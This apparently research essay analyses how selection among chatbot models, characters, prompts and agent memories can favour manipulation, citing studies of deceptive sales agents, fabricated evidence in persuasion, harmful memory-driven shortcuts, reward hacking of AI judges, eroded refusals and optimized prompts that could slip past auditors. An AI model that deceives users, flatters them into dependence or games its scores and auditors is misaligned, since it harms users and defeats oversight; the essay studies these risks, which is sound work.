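Chai then let outside developers fine-tune models of 7 or 13 billion parameters on any data they liked and submit them, according to a white paper by the company (Chai, 2024). Chai's *Building the next generation of LLM platforms* reports more than 100 of these developers, compared with more than 500,000 people who have created characters. Chai offered the most successful developers a share of $1 million. Beauchamp told Latent Space that the payments hadn't made people submit models any faster, but had helped them afford computing time.

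Chai shows users replies from two models and asks which is better. It needs about 5,000 replies to rank a new model, which takes around three hours, whereas its old retention tests took 30 days. With the faster method it could evaluate 20 to 50 models a day, after struggling to evaluate five a month. Beauchamp says that a developer's first model nearly always scores badly. The developer tries one idea after another, often with no improvement, and keeps whatever finally raises the score. Chai's competition therefore has both fast repetition and strong inheritance, a combination that ordinary version selection usually lacks.

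Chai's *Introducing: Chaiverse-v0.0.1 65B* reports that the company had put more than 7,000 models in front of users in 12 months. Chai has since raised its count of distinct models served to 51,000. The announcement also introduced a model from the competition, which became the default for all users. According to Chai, it beat the previous default by 32 per cent on intelligence, 47 per cent on creativity and 55 per cent on alignment. Chai doesn't explain how it calculated these gains. It uses "alignment" to mean respecting the user's intent, so a sycophantic model could do very well on that measure.

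Beauchamp describes discarding the worst 80 per cent of models and then combining good ones with different strengths. Keeping the top fifth gives a selection intensity of 1.4, not much more than the 1.03 from choosing the best of four, although Chai narrows the field further afterwards. Choosing the single best of 7,000 models would give about 3.8. Chai's larger advantage is speed, because ten rounds take ten weeks instead of about two years if developers build on what worked the week before.

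The quick test is quite accurate for what it measures. If two models are about equally popular, chance typically shifts one model's share of wins in 5,000 comparisons by only 0.7 percentage points. Replacing the 30-day test with the quick one gave Chai many more rounds of selection but weakened selection for slow effects such as growing dependence, although flattery that pleases people immediately can still win.

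Competition among submitted models is also only one of the pressures on Chai's product. Chai reports in its timeline that in May 2023 it trained a model to make users less likely to end a chat. It credits later rounds of training on user preferences with engagement gains of 20 and 15 per cent, and describes recent research as aimed at increasing revenue and screen time. If Chai's chatbots have become more manipulative, outsiders can't tell how much of that comes from the competition.

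There is some evidence that selecting hard for engagement doesn't reliably produce manipulation, or at least not in an obvious way. Of the five apps that De Freitas and colleagues found pressuring users to stay, Chai, which selects hard for engagement, did it least often. But the apps differ in their models, characters and users, and an audit of goodbyes can't detect flattery or growing dependence. The result counts against the simplest version of the worry, that more selection for engagement means more manipulation of every kind.

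### What a prompt alone can change

Most operators don't train models and can change only the instructions they give them. Selection among their variants can therefore have little effect on manipulation unless instructions alone can change how manipulative a model is.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. GPT-4o played a user with a given personality and a problem, such as a difficult purchase or a need for emotional support, and talked to the model for four turns. Another copy of GPT-4o then rated the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative tactics. It also rated how well the user had kept their own judgement. For the comparison, the researchers gave the model either a harmful goal, such as prolonging the dialogue or making the user more dependent, or a benign instruction to be objective and respect the user's autonomy.

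With the harmful goals, DeepSeek-V3.2's score for encouraging dependency rose by 0.70 points and its score for emotional blackmail rose by 0.36. With the benign instruction, the scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03. The choice of prompt therefore changed the dependency score by about two points on a ten-point scale. The simulated users became less independent with the harmful goals and more independent with the benign instruction.

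The harmful goals also made DeepSeek-V3.2 invent fewer facts and claim false authority less often. A tester who looked mainly for false statements could conclude that such a prompt had made the model more honest, even though the model was putting more emotional pressure on users.

GPT-5.4 behaved almost the same under both kinds of prompt. Some of its scores fluctuated, but its users kept their independence equally well, and its use of the most openly harmful tactics didn't change. Yue and colleagues think stronger safety training may explain this. So, at least by these methods, an operator could try thousands of prompts without finding one that makes GPT-5.4 much more manipulative than the rest do.

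As in the example of engineers experimenting with tone, selection shifts manipulation in proportion to the square of how widely the candidates vary. If prompts make one model's manipulation vary only a quarter as widely as another's, selection among those prompts shifts it about a sixteenth as much, other things being equal. A company that trains a model to resist manipulative instructions therefore also weakens selection among all the prompts its customers write, though operators can still switch to a more compliant model.

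The size of these effects in real use is uncertain. The users were simulated, the conversations lasted only four turns, and the judge read the model's written reasoning as well as its replies. Every scenario also seems to have included an instruction about the assistant's main objective, so the starting point may not have been neutral. That could be why benign instructions changed DeepSeek-V3.2 more than harmful ones did.

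### What large numbers add

By the earlier formula, going from four candidates to 100,000 raises the expected shift in manipulation from 0.22 to 0.93 standard deviations, a little over fourfold. That assumes the measurements are equally reliable in both cases, but they usually won't be with so many variants.

Selection among a large number of characters can be surprisingly weak if each has few users. Suppose there are 100,000 characters with 373 chats each and, generously, that every chat is with a different person. If about 31 per cent of people come back, chance will typically move a character's measured return rate by 2.4 percentage points. If the characters' true return rates vary as little as those of the four versions in the original example, the reliability of the measured rates is only 0.03. The best-scoring character would then be about 0.23 standard deviations more manipulative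 than average, about the same as the best of four versions in a proper A/B test. Characters probably vary much more than updates to one model, which would raise the figure.

Users also don't all move to the most appealing character. Suppose the most popular 1.6 per cent of Character.AI's characters shared 80 per cent of the chats equally. If appeal follows a bell curve, the average chat would be with a character about 2.0 standard deviations above the average in measured appeal. With r at 0.3 and reliability at 0.5, that character would be 0.42 standard deviations more manipulative than average. So choice among 3 million characters would increase the manipulation users experience by only about twice as much as one choice among four versions. In reality, chats are distributed less equally, with the very top characters getting far more than the rest, but luck and famous names also explain much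 of their success.

The number of variants matters much more when a strategy is rare. If one variant in 10,000 has a working method for exploiting vulnerable people, a group of four has a 0.04 per cent chance of including one, while a group of 100,000 almost certainly does. Such a variant still has to be selected to reach many users, and in a large catalogue it may go unnoticed, with only a few dozen chats.

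But such a strategy can succeed when users choose for themselves, even if an A/B test would miss it. In an A/B test, the other users dilute the effect of a tactic that works on only a vulnerable 2 per cent, but a character doesn't have to appeal to everyone. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users in late 2024, and 2 per cent of that is 400,000 people. If even a tenth of them found a character that exploited their loneliness, it would have about a hundred times as many users as the median character has chats. This seems to me the strongest way that large numbers weaken the original argument, because manipulation doesn't have to correlate highly with success on average, and no company has to install the winner for everyone.

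Whether manipulation then builds up from one variant to the next depends on how much creators copy from successful characters. Character creators can see which greetings attract chats. The ten creators with the most followers had each written between 100 and 700 characters and drawn at least 216 million chats, so they could learn what works and repeat it. Lee and Joseph found large groups of characters with similar stories, but shared tastes would produce these as easily as imitation would.

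A platform's operator can also undo much of this at once. Every character on Character.AI depends on the company's models, so retraining those models to be less manipulative could change millions of characters without anyone rewriting a prompt. A downloaded fine-tune is harder to correct because the person who has it can keep using the old weights.

Many operators care more about other things than about how long people chat. Irvine and colleagues found that adding one second of delay to Chai's replies shortened conversations by 3 per cent, so a fast model has an advantage regardless of how it behaves. Cost also matters, and Lu and colleagues estimated that GPT-3.5 needed about 20 times as much computation as the mixture that beat it. A business that uses a chatbot to answer billing questions may even prefer short conversations, and would drop a prompt that kept customers talking.

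Even when a business does profit from manipulation, other businesses may not copy it, because they can see that it is selling more but usually can't read its chatbot's instructions.

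## Agent configurations and automated search

A business can use software to search for profitable instructions instead of reading its competitors'. The operator supplies example tasks and a way to score the results, and a program writes new configurations, tries them and keeps the best. Each round takes some computing time rather than a product launch, so the program can run many rounds.

### How a prompt optimizer works

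Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a program that rewrites an AI system's prompts and leaves the model's weights alone. The operator gives GEPA a simple starting prompt, a set of tasks, a score and a budget of trials, where a trial is one attempt at one task. GEPA reserves some tasks for comparing prompts and then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a prompt from its pool, which at first contains only the original.
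2. It runs the system on a small batch of tasks and records the reasoning, the use of tools, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message.
3. It shows these records to a language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. It runs the new prompt on the same batch. If the score hasn't risen, it discards the prompt. Otherwise it adds the prompt to the pool and scores it on the reserved tasks.

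When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the reserved tasks. In one case, the starting prompt was a single line asking for a search query, and the final prompt was a long set of instructions, including one to look for what the first document had left out rather than just rephrase the question.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning on six benchmarks, using Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 trials per benchmark, while reinforcement learning used 24,000. GEPA did better on five of the six benchmarks. The average score was 45.2 before optimisation, 48.9 after reinforcement learning and 54.9 after GEPA. GEPA used most of its trials to compare prompts, and needed feedback from only 79 to 737 training trials to find its best prompts.

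GEPA keeps any prompt that does best on at least one reserved task, unless another prompt makes it redundant. It then picks one of these at random to build on, favouring those that lead on more tasks. On four benchmarks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the program always built on the prompt with the best average and tended to get stuck.

This rule could preserve targeted manipulation, which an A/B test tends to miss. If each reserved task were a simulated customer, a prompt that did best with one lonely customer by manipulating them would stay in the pool, and later rewrites could add instructions for other customers. The final choice depends on the average score, but by then the manipulative tactic might be one paragraph in a prompt that also does well with everyone else.

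### Which premises fail

This kind of search doesn't fit the premise that developers choose among a handful of versions a few times a year. GEPA doesn't need a huge number of candidates, though. On a privacy benchmark, its best prompt was only the eleventh it had added to the pool. Its advantage comes from repeated rounds with strong inheritance, because each new prompt is an edited copy of an old one. By the earlier formula, that moves a trait further than having many candidates does.

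A language model designs the differences between prompts to raise the score. Suppose a shop scores prompts by sales, and its records show customers leaving when the chatbot mentions a return fee. The model rewriting the prompts could add an instruction not to mention the fee unless the customer asks. It can read the conversation and connect the lost sale with the sentence that preceded it, whereas an A/B test would show only which version sold more.

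A prompt has to pass only the tests that the operator chooses to build into the loop. A large laboratory could include thousands of conversations that check for manipulation, while a small shop may have only its sales figures to judge prompts by.

The premise about gradient training still holds in part, because if a model resists manipulative instructions, as GPT-5.4 did in tests by Yue and colleagues, there is little manipulative behavior for a search over prompts to select.

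The need for a quick score also limits automated search. An operator who waits to see whether customers come back the next day can run only one round a day, however fast the software is. Faster rounds must rely on immediate signals, such as a sale or a simulated customer's rating, which miss slow effects as Chai's quick test does.

### Selection that rewards changing the user

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues tested whether repeated selection can favour influence over users that training alone wouldn't teach. Their method, population-based training, replaces the worst learners with copies of the best after a fixed number of steps, called the interval. Engineers normally use it to tune settings such as the learning rate, but it also copies the learners' weights, so it can select behaviour directly.

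The clearest of the experiments is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers every reward in the next round by a full point. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. To make the agents short-sighted, the researchers gave future rewards a weight of zero, so each gradient step depended only on the current round. Agents that trained alone learned to defect, as the researchers intended.

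Population-based training changed this even though the rewards stayed the same. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, with various intervals between rounds of selection. Cooperation became common when populations were large and intervals were short. Large populations were more likely to contain an unusual agent that cooperated, and short intervals gave selection more opportunities to copy it.

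One reason is that selection compares agents after several rounds, when cooperators have begun to benefit from their earlier moves. But cooperation also appeared when selection took place after every round, because an agent's score in each round depends on what it did before. An agent that switches to defecting gains half a point once. After that, its previous move is always a defection, so it scores −0.5 while the cooperators score 0, and selection soon removes it.

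Krueger and colleagues also exposed such an incentive without selection between agents, using Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent mostly cooperated, although this happened only with a particular starting memory.

The simulated news service is closer to manipulation. It had ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict which article a user would click, and put that article at the top of the page. Seeing an article there always made users of that type more interested in similar articles, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. The network learned only from the accuracy of its current prediction, not from later results. Selection among 20 networks every ten steps also used accuracy, but it could favour a network whose users had become easier to predict.

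Selection made the networks more accurate, but it increased the change in their users only when the networks were already more than about 60 per cent accurate. Below that, selection was associated with less change in users than ordinary training was. Apparently a network has to predict fairly well before it can benefit from making its users more predictable.

The proposed remedy was to move every agent to a different copy of the environment at each step. An agent that cooperates then improves the next round for whichever agent arrives after it, without benefiting itself. In the prisoner's dilemma this nearly eliminated cooperation, except with ten agents and selection after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. The remedy didn't work in the news service. Krueger and colleagues think it was unsuitable there because the users in different copies had diverged,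 so the best recommendations also differed.

An operator could try something similar by assigning each user to a different configuration every day. No configuration would then get credit for creating a habit or for teaching someone well for a month, so the operator would also lose a way to measure real usefulness.

This early work used very small systems, and the researchers built users' susceptibility into the simulation. The closest later work with language models is by Pilgrim and colleagues, who found that selection on cost lowered accuracy in a simulated market. Nobody seems to have repeated the news experiment with agent configurations and real users.

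### Searching for persuasion and sales

Recent experiments come closer to the commercial case by letting agents rewrite their own instructions to win business. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each agent had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timetable. GPT-4o played the client and chose a winner based on the agents' public statements. Another copy of GPT-4o saw the private profiles and counted the false claims. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its instructions.

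When the instructions didn't mention deception, win rates for the six models rose from 2–10 per cent to 20–48 per cent. The share of turns containing deception also rose for every model, from 64 to 78 per cent for GPT-5. But the agents were deceptive from the start, telling at least one falsehood in 84–94 per cent of sessions.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives can't displace. Their experiment can't establish that, because each agent rewrote its instructions only once and the experiment didn't select among several rewrites. In terms of the Price equation, it measures the change between parent and offspring but not selection. The experiment suggests that a model trying to improve a sales prompt will often propose deceptive changes, which selection could then act on.

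It also doesn't show that honesty loses, since Gemini 2.5 Pro won every bid when Ying and colleagues told the agents to look for honest strategies. Even with that instruction, though, Gemini and Kimi K2 made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with fewer than four for agents without guidance, although they concentrated them in fewer turns. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as rhetorical effort, but they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims.

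Agents using instructions that Gemini and Qwen3-Max developed in one scenario under deceptive guidance won every bid in nine other scenarios. Agents using Qwen's honest instructions won 67 per cent, compared with 11 to 22 per cent for agents using their original instructions. An operator who wanted an honest sales agent could therefore get most of the improvement, at least with GPT-4o as the customer.

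*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on which tactics a persuasion score rewards. The researchers used records of historical trials at the Old Bailey in London. One model acted as a prosecutor and tried to persuade another model acting as a juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify any evidence it invented. When they trained the weights of a 4-billion-parameter prosecutor only to shift the belief of a juror who was hard to convince, it went from about one fabricated claim per case to more than six.

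That is gradient training, not a search over prompts. But Wei and colleagues also examined 8,800 conversations from models without this training, using prompts that ranged from basic instructions to a full list of tactics. After controlling for differences between cases, models and types of prompt, they found that the tactics most strongly associated with success included misrepresenting evidence, pressing the juror to change its mind and inventing facts, as well as some legitimate tactics, such as logical argument.

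This nearly estimates the sign of r, which here is positive for several kinds of manipulation. A program that kept whichever prompt persuaded this juror best would probably keep some of those kinds of manipulation. However, the comparison is between conversations, not configurations, and the same model both played the juror and identified the tactics. A fabrication it failed to recognise could affect both its verdict and its count of tactics.

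*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) evolves persuasive strategies for debates between models, and its ethics statement acknowledges that persuasion can reward deception. No experiment yet seems to combine a search over many prompts for sales or retention with measurements of deception and a control in which the program keeps prompts at random. Without that control, researchers can't separate the effect of selection from the rewriting model's own tendency to add deceptive advice.

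### Agents that change their own memory

An agent can also change without anyone rewriting its prompt if it stores records of past conversations and uses them later. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that saves successful and failed attempts and adds the relevant ones to the prompt for a new task. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance in which a harmful shortcut had earned good feedback, then gave seven leading models a new request.

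In one medical case, the stored records favoured reassurance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each took the shortcut in more than 60 per cent of cases, but none did so without the records. Because the researchers wrote the records to be misleading, these figures measure how strongly models follow such records, not how often misleading records accumulate.

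In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, the agent's behaviour was stable for the first 50 or so. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with high ratings. By the sixtieth conversation, its score on the safety test had fallen sharply. Giving away refunds exploits the shop more than the customer, so this isn't manipulation of users. But a single lucky success with a compliment or an invented deadline could start the same process.

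The behavioral selection model that Alex Mallen applied to testing before release also implies that entries in a memory shared by many agents can be selected. An entry that leads agents to get good ratings is more likely to be kept, retrieved and copied into new entries, whatever it recommends. No agent has to intend this, and the AI model's weights stay the same.

Suppose 1 per cent of the notes in an agent system's shared memory recommend exaggerating how little stock is left, and each round of tidying and copying multiplies the ratio of these notes to the others by 1.1. After 50 rounds, they make up about 54 per cent of the notes. The system could complete 50 rounds in a few weeks, whereas a company that releases five or six versions a year would need about nine years for 50 rounds of selection.

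Shao and colleagues reduced the average rate of harmful shortcuts from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent by telling agents to treat stored records as references, not rules, and to decide independently. An operator can also delete a bad record for every agent at once, which is much easier than removing a learned behaviour from a model's weights.

### Evidence from products

All the results on persuasion and memory come from simulations. Wahi reports two incidents from production, neither of which involves manipulating users. In one, after an optimizer changed a prompt, the share of explanations accepted by an AI judge rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before. In the other, incorrectly labelled examples led to the removal of correct compliance rules from the prompt.

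These are one author's accounts of his own work, but they show that a search can exploit its score outside a laboratory. The mechanism in the second incident is especially relevant to sales. If a rule that requires the chatbot to mention cancellation rights reduces sales, a program that selects on sales would tend to drop the rule, which would make the chatbot more misleading without adding any deceptive instruction.

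There is little public evidence on how many companies run automated searches that optimize for sales or return visits, or on what the winning prompts contain. Companies can have commercial reasons to keep this information secret.

### Reading the winner

The operator can at least read the winning prompt. Researchers ran GEPA on tasks whose scores could be exploited, according to a summary published by MATS, a research training programme. The optimized prompts described the exploits in plain language. When the researchers deleted these descriptions, the model behaved better and kept its legitimate performance gains. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, a post about the same work, explains that the weights don't change, so whatever GEPA learns has to be in the prompt.

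People can read and edit the instructions in an agent configuration. If the search produced a sentence telling the agent to invent a deadline, someone could find and delete it in about an hour. This is a substantial advantage over gradient training and version selection, where nobody can find flattery in a list of weights and remove it. It also weakens the argument that large numbers of agent configurations make manipulation inevitable.

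But a readable configuration can have effects that a reader wouldn't predict. Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA to make a model perform worse. The resulting prompt kept the task and required answer format but added facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 76 to 10 per cent, mostly because it copied a placeholder from the instructions instead of filling in its answer.

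According to the post on legibility, the same advantage should hold when a program optimizes the control code around a model. An experiment by Shao and colleagues gives reason to doubt this. They used a search program called AFlow to improve a coding agent's workflow over 20 rounds, selecting only on programming performance. The agent's refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, although nothing in the winning workflow looked dangerous. The workflow generated three answers independently and combined them in a final step, which tended to favour the most detailed one.

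Arithmetic can account for most of this correlated shift. If each answer is a refusal with probability 0.363, and the final step always prefers an answer to a refusal, the agent refuses only when all three answers are refusals. If the answers are independent, that probability is 0.363³, or 4.8 per cent. An auditor could miss this when reading the workflow but would see it immediately by testing refusals before and after the search. Adding a safety instruction to the final step raised the refusal rate only to 13.1 per cent.

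An optimized prompt can also be too long for a reader to check properly. *PREFPO*, which introduces another optimizer, reports that existing methods produced prompts that were 14.7 times as long as the originals or had 34 per cent repetition. Comparing the winning prompt with the original is therefore more useful than reading it alone, and is the only way to notice a rule that the search has deleted.

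The effect of an audit also depends on how the operator uses the result. Suppose a search raises the share of pushy answers from 10 to 18 per cent, with 6 points of the increase coming from an explicit instruction and 2 from wording that looks harmless. Deleting the instruction reduces the share to 12 per cent. If the operator then restarts the search with the same score, the instruction will raise the score again and can return in different words. If the auditor's objections go into the feedback for each rewrite, the search can favour wording that the auditor accepts. An audit is safer when the operator keeps it separate from the search, tests the winning configuration's behaviour as well as its text, and changes the score whenever the same tactic comes back. The operator also has to be willing to give up the sales that the tactic brings in.
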